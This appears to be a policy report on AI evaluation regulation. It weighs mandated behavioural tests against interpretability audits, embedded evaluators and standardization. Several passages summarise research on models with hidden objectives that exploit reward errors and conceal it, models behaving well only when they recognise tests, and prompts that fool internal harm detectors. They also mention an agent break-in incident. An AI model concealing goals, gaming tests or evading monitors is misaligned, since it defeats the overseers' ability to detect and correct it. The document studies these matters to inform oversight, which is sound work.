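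Large companies have an advantage because they can afford better evaluations and help define good practice. A leading developer might promote an expensive test that smaller rivals couldn't run. The Code allows simpler compliance for small companies and encourages developers to share methods, which should help. Outside researchers also need a say, as environmental groups have in Seville.

A company may also have a reason to hide a better method. If it publishes a more sensitive test, a regulator may require it, and the company's own model may fail. German economists call a similar temptation in pollution control a "cartel of silence among chief engineers". Public institutes that develop their own tests are valuable because they have no product to protect.

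### Deadlines, a funded body and automatic expiry

The European and American clauses both set review periods, and officials exceeded both. A deadline works better if someone can enforce it, as environmental groups did with the power plant limits. It should also require a decision about the method, with reasons, because the American duty to review allowed the EPA to leave old limits in place for decades.

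A permanent, funded body is more likely to notice a better method. The bureau in Seville has maintained working groups across dozens of industries, and by 2020 the EU had adopted 17 sets of conclusions under the directive. But its standard timetable of at least 24 months is longer than the 14 months that FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted, so an AI body would need a much faster procedure. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and recommended a team to follow frontier research because nobody had that job at the time. They wanted ongoing guidance between the Code's regular reviews, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

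An automatic expiry date helps only if the old method lapses on that date. The EU bans mercury in most electrical equipment, with temporary exemptions where substitutes aren't practicable. The exemption for many fluorescent lamps was due to end in July 2016, but the rules kept it in force while the Commission considered an application for renewal. The Commission took more than five years to decide, although LED lamps were improving quickly. An expiry date for an approved AI test should therefore take effect even if a review is late.

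Expiry is less disruptive when combined with a state-of-the-art clause. OECD countries could not easily delete a chemical test without a replacement. If an approved AI test lapsed under Article 55, however, developers would lose only the assurance that the test was enough, and would still have to evaluate their models by the best current method.

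## Whether required behavioural tests crowd out interpretability audits and other methods

A state-of-the-art clause can require a better method only after someone has developed one. Critics fear that required behavioural tests will crowd out work on alternatives such as interpretability audits. The multitask model predicts this if the two compete for the same resources. The best evidence of such crowding out in practice comes from schools.

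### High-stakes exams in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to pupils' reading and mathematics scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Pupils in certain grades who scored too low had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation.

In a 2005 study, the economist Brian Jacob compared Chicago's scores after its exam became high-stakes with what earlier trends predicted, and with changes in other large Midwestern cities. Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply by both comparisons, but younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state exam. From answers to individual questions, Jacob concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the exam and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also put less effort into science and social studies,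 which carried no consequences, and placed more pupils in special education.

The comparison with other cities makes it unlikely that a national trend explains the results. Direct evidence on teaching time is weaker. In a 2007 Center on Education Policy survey, which had no control group, 62% of American school districts reported spending more time on English or mathematics in elementary schools since a national testing law took effect, and 44% reported cutting time for other subjects or activities.

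An AI company can hire more people to run required behavioural tests, and a new rule may persuade it to, whereas a school with a fixed number of hours in the day has to cut something to add reading lessons. But few people know how to test frontier models, so the company may hire them from a nonprofit that was working on something else.

### Risks missing from public benchmarks

No study like Jacob's exists for AI. *Bench-2-CoP* comes closest to identifying the AI equivalent of the untested subjects. It reviewed the technical documents of five leading developers to see which benchmarks they used, then selected six potentially relevant to the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 89% of the 194,955 questions. *Bench-2-CoP* used a language model to sort the questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code,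 and checked the results against 597 questions that people had labelled.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The choice of benchmarks partly explains these gaps. All six consist of questions and answers, whereas evaluators usually test for self-replication by giving a model tools and a task. The researchers also found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biological tests from SecureBio that weren't among the six. Developers may therefore have tested for some of the neglected risks in other ways.

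This gap in public benchmarks arose before the EU's duties could have had much effect, so it doesn't show that a mandate crowded anything out. If anything, the study suggests that without a mandate, developers neglect some serious risks, and that a rule based on the Code's list could make them give those risks more attention.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Interpretability researchers hope to detect models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Apollo Research calls for outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals ("white-box" access) for the same reason.

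In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had hidden in a model. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit such errors, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and the researchers trained it not to admit this.

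Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

Four teams is a very small sample, and the successful ones could both look inside the model and search training documents that described the errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors more access than for interpretability in particular.

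A larger study in 2026 was less favourable to interpretability. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent audit them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with behavioural tools that generated varied prompts. The agent also had more success with models trained on documents about the behaviour than with models trained on examples of it, so Marks's auditors may have had an easier case.

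Both studies used behaviours that researchers had put into the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, warns that results can vary a great deal depending on how the model was trained. It's also unclear whether a tool that finds an implanted behaviour would find one that arose naturally. If required tests are crowding out interpretability audits, researchers can't yet tell how much is being lost, because they don't know how much the audits would find.

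### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic already uses interpretability alongside behavioural tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers did what they believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals. When they suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more in some evaluations. They later did something similar with Opus 4.6.

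In these cases the two methods complemented each other. A behavioural test showed that a model behaved well, and the researchers then examined whether it did so because it had recognised the test. Someone required to run the behavioural test would have more reason to examine this too.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit also came less than two months after the EU's duties for frontier models began to apply. If those duties had strongly crowded out interpretability, Anthropic would probably not have done more of it. But Anthropic had a large interpretability team long before the law, and it might have done more without the new duties. Its system cards also can't show what happened at companies that were already less interested in interpretability.

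### Safety cases

A regulator could require a safety case and let the developer choose the tests that support it. The developer would divide its overall safety claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

Apollo's first assessment inside OpenAI follows this pattern. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work there for four months and examine four claims:

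- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming don't provoke subversion.
- Models haven't attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Ordinary behavioural tests mainly check the second claim. To check the others, Apollo needs training records, evidence from internal use, and tests of the monitoring system. If models learn to recognise red-teaming, the second claim loses much of its support, but the other three may still hold. Readers of the case could see how much of the argument depended on the failing test, and the developer could replace that test without a change to the rule.

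Safety cases can become a formality too. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had therefore missed serious dangers. An AI developer could likewise write a long argument for a conclusion it had already reached. Outside evaluators who try to disprove the developer's claims offer some protection.

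### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". The promises followed a series of incidents, including a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An embedded evaluator can examine development and procedures directly and change methods during the investigation.

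The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It says companies should host several organisations with different expertise, protect them from retaliation, and let them publish their findings with only limited, temporary redactions. It also says evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and be able to speak to employees in private.

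*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the choices in more detail. Disclosure, for example, could range from nothing to a detailed report, and evaluators might take serious concerns to a senior employee, the board or a government. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

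The first two programmes meet these conditions to different degrees. Anthropic announced in October that METR would have employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms for METR's six staff. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Researchers criticise these agreements in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

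| | Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as senior staff doing comparable work | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Depends on the assessment; includes some models, training data and monitoring systems, but not internal Slack messages |
| Staff | Direct, private conversations | METR has proposed private interviews | Mostly with approved employees; assessors can ask for others |
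| Publication | Evaluators control the text; temporary redactions for specific reasons | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | After redactions; Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

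Other arrangements under these programmes are also much narrower than METR's with Anthropic. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. The companies choose their own evaluators, as NDTV notes, and Common Criteria certification has the same weakness.

Even very good access is only a starting point, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) emphasises. An evaluator working inside Anthropic still needs to decide what observation would count against a claim of safety, and whether the available methods could detect it. A six-month search that finds no faults is much more persuasive if the evaluators have first shown that they can find one that was planted deliberately.

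Under OpenAI's embedding programme, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. They will mainly help OpenAI's own staff but will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Even so, a major developer is bringing in more interpretability researchers while EU law already requires it to run behavioural tests, which is some evidence against crowding out.

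The same few organisations do much of the outside work, though. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI. If an ordinary pre-release evaluation took three people one month, the same team could do eight instead. A law that required such evaluations for every new model could leave Apollo with too few people for longer investigations, even if every developer was willing to host one.

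Governments may soon require AI companies to embed evaluators. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended evaluators with employee-like access and suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. A rule about access leaves evaluators free to change their methods, but it has to define access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and they propose defined levels of access, up to white-box.

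### The case against requiring interpretability

Requiring interpretability audits now would mean requiring a method whose error rate nobody knows. If auditors find no hidden goal, the model may not have one, or their tools may have missed it. They can measure how often they find goals that researchers have planted, but goals that arise on their own in training may be harder to find. A regulator could treat a clean audit as proof of safety when the tools had missed a hidden goal.

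Behavioural tests are also immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems get more complex. Rejecting interpretability as immature while requiring behavioural tests without question would be inconsistent. In practice, though, a behavioural test can at least show that a model is able to do something dangerous, whereas an ambiguous signal inside a model may show very little.

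An interpretability mandate could also ossify, perhaps faster than a behavioural one. In 2024 a regulator might reasonably have required sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that these did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and gave research on them a lower priority. The same month, a sparse autoencoder was one of the tools that helped Marks's teams. A legal requirement would have favoured one answer while researchers still disagreed about what the technique was good for.

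Interpretability audits are also subject to Goodhart's law, because developers might train models, deliberately or not, to satisfy the required detector. In a 2024 study, Luke Bailey and colleagues designed prompts that changed a model's internal activity so that detectors no longer flagged harmful requests. In some cases, the share of attacks that a detector caught fell from 100% to zero, while 90% of the attacks still worked.

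A regulator could require developers to give auditors access to the model's internals and to fund some work using methods the auditors choose, without mandating a particular technique. It could also pay for interpretability research directly until the error rates of interpretability methods are better known.

### How much evaluation a regulator can demand

EU law limits the burden a regulator can impose. Mougan and colleagues explain that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it is at least minimally effective for a legitimate aim. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

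The first condition could help remove outdated tests, because a developer could argue that a saturated benchmark is unsuitable if it no longer gives useful information about a frontier model. The second condition, necessity, makes it harder to require interpretability audits. A developer could cite Sheshadri's results to argue that varied prompts find hidden behaviour just as well at a lower cost. To justify the audit, the regulator would need evidence that it finds something the prompts miss, because necessity rules out a measure only when a cheaper one works equally well.

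In practice, proportionality may favour automated behavioural tests, because their costs are small and easy to calculate, while the benefit of an interpretability audit is uncertain. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators have little guidance on when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. But regulators have some discretion in complex cases, so they could justify requiring an expensive audit for only a few very capable models.

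### If AI makes compliance cheap

Crowding out matters less if required tests need hardly any staff. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to run evaluations, write up the results, monitor for incidents and notify regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both think automation could reduce the conflict between safety and innovation.

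Suppose, for illustration, that required tests occupy 10 of a developer's 50 safety staff. If AI takes over 80% of this work, the tests need only 2 people and the other 8 can do something else. Automation could therefore reduce crowding out even as rules become more demanding.

Required behavioural tests might crowd out interpretability audits even if AI automates much of the compliance work. Long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power, which interpretability researchers also need. If a developer's own model runs the tests, someone has to check that model as well. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that rules can remain costly after AI has automated many of the tasks.

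Under proposed "automatability triggers", a rule would take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. This would prevent a rule from diverting many staff in its early years. But simple automated benchmarks would probably become mandatory first, and methods that need expert judgement last. The required tests could then take little time but reveal few problems. A regulator could reduce this risk by applying the trigger only to routine tests and setting a separate date for deeper evaluations.

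### Data that could reveal crowding out

Nobody has shown that required behavioural tests have crowded out interpretability audits or other methods. Jacob's study and economic theory give good reason to expect this, but most of the visible evidence since August 2025 suggests the opposite. Developers have begun to include interpretability work in system cards and to admit embedded evaluators. This evidence comes from a few companies under unusual public pressure, and EU enforcement has barely begun, so stronger effects could still appear.

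To find out whether required tests crowd out other methods, researchers would need each developer's records of staff hours and computing time, divided between required tests, other behavioural tests, interpretability and safety cases. The hours spent on each method matter more than its share of the total. If a company doubles its safety work from 100,000 to 200,000 hours after a rule takes effect, and interpretability falls from 30% to 20% of the total, interpretability work still grows from 30,000 to 40,000 hours. But if similar companies outside the rule increased their interpretability hours by half, the company might have reached 45,000 hours without the rule, so the rule may have reduced its interpretability work by 5,000 hours.

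Data from outside evaluators would help too. METR and Apollo could record how often they turn down deeper investigations because their staff are busy with required tests. Public institutes could publish how they divide their budgets between running established tests and developing new methods.

Embedded evaluators could collect some of the company data. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast the company is developing AI, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. Total hours by type of safety work should be less sensitive than details of how Anthropic trains its models.

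Australia has no rule yet, so developers could give researchers a baseline by starting to keep comparable records now. Finding a control group will be harder, since most leading developers will probably want to sell in Australia. With so few companies, one firm's decision to expand or close an interpretability team could also hide the law's effect. Researchers would therefore need to ask managers why they moved staff, as well as count the hours.

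## Whether early standardization speeds or slows evaluation science

Interpretability audits and behavioural tests are both immature, so some researchers and companies want governments to wait for better science before standardizing AI evaluation. Others expect the science to improve faster once governments agree on common requirements. They disagree partly because people use "standardization" to mean several different things.

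### Four meanings of standardization

Governments can share a vocabulary and a format for reporting results, so that a regulator in Canada can tell what an evaluator in Japan did. They can share tools, such as software for running tests. They can share a test, with the same tasks and scoring for every model. Or they can write a pass mark into law and forbid developers to release a model that falls short.

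*Standards and innovation* (Blind, 2022), a paper for the standards body ISO, describes four economic functions of standards: recording knowledge, making products compatible, reducing variety and guaranteeing a minimum quality. Reducing variety is the most likely to discourage radical innovation, because it can favour one technology before anyone knows which is best. Compatibility can encourage innovation. Phone makers can replace a chip with a better one because the connections are standard, and evaluators could replace a test just as easily if their software used a common format.

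| What governments standardize | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting | Others can understand and check a result | New kinds of evidence may not fit the form |
| Tools | Evaluators don't each have to build their own | Evaluators may choose whatever the software already runs |
| A test | Scores are comparable | Developers tune models to it, and alternatives get less attention |
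| A legal pass mark | It can keep a dangerous model off the market | Developers have the strongest reason to tune, and the law is slow to change |

Goodhart's law and the diversion of effort count much more against shared tests and pass marks than against shared reporting. A developer gains little by optimising its model for a reporting form. Lock-in, if it happens, could affect tools as well.

### Standards and innovation in firms

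Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms about their innovation activities. They estimated how formal standards and regulation affected firms' innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it puts in. The effects depended on how uncertain the firm's market was:

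| Market | Formal standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| High uncertainty | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

The theory draws on regulatory capture and on the gap between what firms and regulators know. In a settled market, established firms can use a standards committee to protect their own technology, but a regulator knows enough to write a sensible rule. In an uncertain market, the regulator knows too little, and firms benefit from any standard they can agree on.

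AI evaluation is very uncertain, so this result favours voluntary standards for now and legal requirements later, but only modestly. Firms that innovate well may also be the ones that make good use of standards, and Blind accepts that research on the subject has yet to move from correlations to causes. The survey covers firms' innovation in general, not the quality of safety tests. A rule that makes firms less efficient innovators can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. The EU's harmonised standards are also hard to classify as either voluntary standards or legal requirements, because a committee writes them but companies gain legal benefits by following them.

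Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, compared 26 high-income countries between 1998 and 2018. Countries whose stock of international standards grew tended to spend more on research and development. The median five-year growth in that stock, 31%, was associated with extra spending of 0.03% of GDP, or about 1.5% more than average. National standards had no clear relationship with research spending and were associated with fewer patents.

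Blind and Münch count EU-wide standards as national ones for EU members, so although the result seems to favour international AI standards, the EU can learn little from it about its own standards. It's also unclear how long the association lasts. They report that it almost vanishes after a year, but the other main coefficients in that calculation also shrink about a hundredfold, which suggests that they switched from percentages to fractions. When they related research spending to the standards of five years earlier, the estimate was about as large as before but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

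Other studies suggest that standards affect the kind of innovation as well as the amount. Foucart and Li studied British manufacturers in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* and likened standards to insurance. A firm whose risky new product fails can fall back on the standard solution, which makes failure less costly but gives the firm less reason to attempt something radical. An AI developer could similarly rely on an approved benchmark, making small improvements to it instead of trying a completely different method.

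The best comparison for EN 18286, the EU's first AI Act standard, is probably ISO 9001, since both concern quality management. According to Blind, ISO 9001 can help firms innovate in their processes but sometimes slows new products, and almost half of the studies find no effect on products. A quality management standard is therefore unlikely to affect AI evaluation science much.

Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam (2025), in *Standards and Innovation*, reviewed this literature and found that it mostly covers mature industries, with little on emerging ones. They also report that firms tend to trade off work on standards against patenting and publishing. That could slow progress in AI evaluation, where the few people qualified to draft a standard are often those who would otherwise invent better tests.

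### NIST's text retrieval conferences

NIST has run evaluations that helped research fields without regulating anyone. In 1992 it started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) for researchers who build search systems. Until then, these researchers had no standard way to compare results, and the largest collection they commonly used for testing had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC collection had about 750,000.

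NIST gives every team the same documents and queries. The teams run their own systems and send in the results, and assessors judge which documents are relevant. Everyone then meets at a workshop to discuss what worked and what failed. NIST began adding new tasks, called tracks, in 1994. These have included video, spam and the search for evidence in legal cases.

*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned, puts the cost of the programme from 1991 to 2009 at about $29 million and estimates that each dollar spent brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. It also cites a team that tested each year's version of its search system on the original 1992 collection and found average improvements of 20–25% a year.

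The estimate of benefits relies on researchers' own reports of what TREC was worth to them. Of the 93 American respondents, 77 had attended a workshop, and people who didn't value TREC had little reason to answer. But even if respondents overstated the benefits threefold, the lower estimate would still slightly exceed the costs. The team's improvements are harder to credit to TREC, because search systems would have improved somewhat without it.

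TREC fell behind in one important area, web search. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on information retrieval, but told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections hadn't kept up with those of the search companies. This did little damage, because the companies used their own data. If a law had required search engines to reach a certain score at TREC, the companies would have had to keep tuning them for collections much smaller than the web.

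### Face recognition, with and without a pass mark

NIST has also tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers haven't seen. It publishes each program's error rates by name. In 2018 NIST reported that the best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a very large database, compared with 4% in 2014.

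NIST attributed most of that gain to deep neural networks, which researchers had developed for other purposes, but its tests let buyers see which companies had adopted them successfully. NIST also changed the tests without new legislation. In 2019 it published results for 189 programs by demographic group and found that many of them confused two different people far more often when the people were Black or Asian than when they were white. This came fairly late, after outside researchers had drawn attention to racial bias in commercial face analysis, so regularly updating tests doesn't guarantee that a testing body will look for the right problem.

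Virginia set a pass mark for this voluntary test in 2022. State law lets local police use a face recognition program only if it has identified people correctly at least 98% of the time on a relevant set of photographs in a NIST report, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The mark can exclude poor products, but leading programs already scored well above 98% on good photographs, so it gave their developers no reason to improve them. The law also referred to NIST's testing programme by a name that NIST changed the following year.

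TREC and the face tests share several features that probably matter for AI. Government money paid for both, which helps because no single company can capture the full benefit of a test that everyone uses. Voorhees's presentation *TREC* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency, so a team that did badly at TREC didn't lose its right to sell anything. People were therefore willing to discuss their failures, which Rowe and colleagues call uncommon even among academics. TREC set new tasks every year, and the face tests have accepted new programs continuously since 2017.

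Keeping test data secret seems to matter less. TREC distributes its test collections, while NIST keeps many of its face photographs hidden, and both programmes have been useful.

However, these are two successes, and voluntary tests that achieved nothing would be much harder to list. Both programmes also had good answers to score against. NIST knows who is in a photograph, and a person can read a document and judge whether it's relevant. Evaluators have no comparable answers for whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so a yearly AI conference would have to spend much of its effort working out what to measure.

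### The case for science first

Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) argued that AI evaluations weren't yet reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. It cited a study of open models in which small changes to a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice question, say from (A) to (1), could change a score by about 5 points. With a pass mark of 80%, a model could fail with 78% under one set of labels and pass with 83% under another. A company that lost access to a large market because of such a difference would have good grounds to challenge the result in court.

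The figures come from older models, and evaluators can average over many layouts. Apollo argued more broadly that in a mature field, evaluators can state precisely what a test measures, how much of a model's possible behaviour it covers and how often it gives the wrong answer. Apollo divided a field's development into nascent, maturing and mature stages, and called only the last "ready for law". It placed aviation's mature stage after about 1960, when statistics began to support safety standards.

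The history of aviation doesn't support waiting for a field to mature before passing any law, though. Apollo mentions the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the federal government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. The act came more than thirty years before the stage Apollo treats as mature, and the records from licensing and accident investigations probably helped the field mature. Apollo did allow for norms and basic standards to develop along the way. Its argument is strongest against detailed pass marks and much weaker against laws that require evaluators to report what they do.

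Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation science and its institutions to develop together. They report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. A standard based on common practice then would have left out most of what happens when people use a chatbot.

The history of the thermometer is a good argument for variety in measurement. Early thermometers disagreed, and scientists learned how to build better ones, and what temperature was, by investigating why. If a government had imposed one design, scientists would not have seen those disagreements. But they could learn from them only if they knew how each instrument was made. Agreeing early on one AI test could therefore slow the science, while agreeing early on how to describe tests would help it.

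Weidinger and colleagues also point to government institutions that advanced testing. The law sometimes came before the science and sometimes after it. In 1902, the chemist Harvey Wiley began feeding suspect food additives to volunteers, who became known as the Poison Squad, and Congress passed the first general food and drug law four years later. For cars, Congress acted in 1966, and the resulting safety agency then developed much of the testing. In both cases, the government paid people to do the research.

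Industry groups have argued against mandates on the grounds that the field is immature. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes comments the agency collected on AI accountability. TechNet, a technology industry group, thought it premature to mandate independent audits. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, objected that there were no mature, accepted standards for measuring bias. These groups' members would bear the cost of audits, so they have a stake in the timing, but the HR Policy Association was right that experts still disagreed about how to measure bias. Neither objection includes a way to tell when a mandate would no longer be premature.

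### The case for common requirements now

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, wants regulators to standardize how evaluators report results but not how they obtain them. Each report would give the model version, what access the evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A Japanese regulator could then decide whether an evaluation done for the EU met Japan's threshold. Without a common format, a company might have to prepare separate packages for five regulators.

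A standard reporting form is probably the safest kind of early standardization, partly because it gives researchers the information they need to compare methods. But it isn't completely neutral. A form designed around prompts and scores would suit a behavioural test better than an interpretability audit, and evaluators might treat anything outside the form as optional. Adding an open section for other evidence that regulators must consider would reduce the problem.

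*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* goes further by favouring common evaluations as well as common reports. It concedes that tests need some adaptation to different languages, cultures and uses. Companies save less money and scores become harder to compare when each country adapts a test, but an unadapted test may miss harms that occur mainly in languages other than English.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute favored a more gradual approach, in which evaluators build up best practice that could later inform standards. This keeps methods flexible while they are still changing, but it leaves open who decides when to set the standards. Until then, a regulator under time pressure could treat the best-practice documents as standards.

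Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, worry that AI evaluations are being confused with standards. NIST defines a documentary standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised body. Many AI evaluations come from the companies that sell the models and haven't been developed or approved in this way. When officials talk about these evaluations as though they were standards, they give the companies' tests unearned authority. Decisions about privacy or discrimination can then pass from people who understand those subjects to people who understand AI.

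GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam, for example, was some evidence of its command of legal questions but very little evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's job. A committee of practising lawyers would probably have asked for a different test.

Abdu and Jacobs's criticism is a reason to put company-made tests through a proper process, with open membership and experts in the harm concerned, before any regulator relies on them, not a reason to reject standards as such. That process takes time, so it conflicts with early standardization, particularly of shared tests and pass marks.

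### Whether requirements create evaluators

The strongest argument for acting early is that requirements create paying customers for evaluators, and the money and experience then improve the science. NTIA took this view, and some commenters pointed out that companies have little incentive to pay for outside audits unless a law or a customer demands them. On this view, industry groups are wrong to want standards before requirements, because standards are scarce partly for lack of demand.

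New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a small test of the claim. Since 2023, employers there have had to get a yearly bias audit of any tool the law covers and publish the results. The city specified the main calculation, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that a search of 391 employers' websites found only 18 audit reports. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so an employer with no report wasn't necessarily breaking it. But the requirement created less visible demand for audits than its supporters had hoped.

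The EU's duties for frontier models should do better, since they apply to a handful of well-known companies and the Commission can fine them. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a bigger obstacle there, and Christoph proposes an accreditation procedure that a newcomer could complete within six months. Accreditation can confirm that evaluators are competent, but they have to be trained first. TREC may have helped train people in information retrieval without any mandate. Two-thirds of the academics surveyed by Rowe and colleagues believed it had led more people to take graduate degrees in the field.

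More evaluators don't necessarily produce better evaluations either. A company that makes money from a required test has good reason to run it cheaply and often, but little reason to show that it no longer works. Regulators could correct this with a levy to fund new methods. If ten developers each spent a hypothetical $5 million a year on required evaluations and paid a further 10% as a levy, the fund would receive $5 million a year, more than three times TREC's average annual cost before adjusting for inflation. At that level of spending, a small levy could support a serious research programme.

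### Whether requirements settle open questions too soon

The strongest argument against early standardization is that requirements force regulators to answer questions that scientists haven't answered yet. This is true of a pass mark, since somebody has to choose the number, but much less true of a reporting rule. If experts disagree about how much computing time to give a model, regulators can require evaluators to report how much they gave it.

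A shared test also has to settle some questions, but it can do so provisionally. TREC's assessors couldn't read hundreds of thousands of documents for each query, so they judged only those that the competing systems had ranked highly. Nobody knew at the start how much this shortcut would distort the results. Because NIST shared the collections and judgements, researchers could check, and they found that the assessors missed some relevant documents and often disagreed with one another, but that these problems usually changed the ranking of systems very little. Choosing a method early helped here because people could examine it and NIST was free to change it the next year.

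A legal pass mark takes away some of that freedom, and none of the evidence from firms, TREC or face recognition suggests that one would advance evaluation science. But governments adopt pass marks to stop dangerous products rather than to advance science, and a flawed test might be worth requiring if the alternative is to allow the release of a very dangerous model. How much error to accept depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, which for the most serious AI risks is still largely a matter of judgement.

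Governments could still agree in advance on what a test must achieve before they set a pass mark for it. At a minimum, independent teams should reach the same verdict on the same model, and changing the layout of the questions shouldn't turn a pass into a fail. Researchers should also have compared the test's results at least once with evidence closer to the harm, as they did in the trial with laboratory novices. If a government thinks it can't wait that long, it could require developers to run the test and publish the results, and it could decide case by case how to respond to a worrying score.
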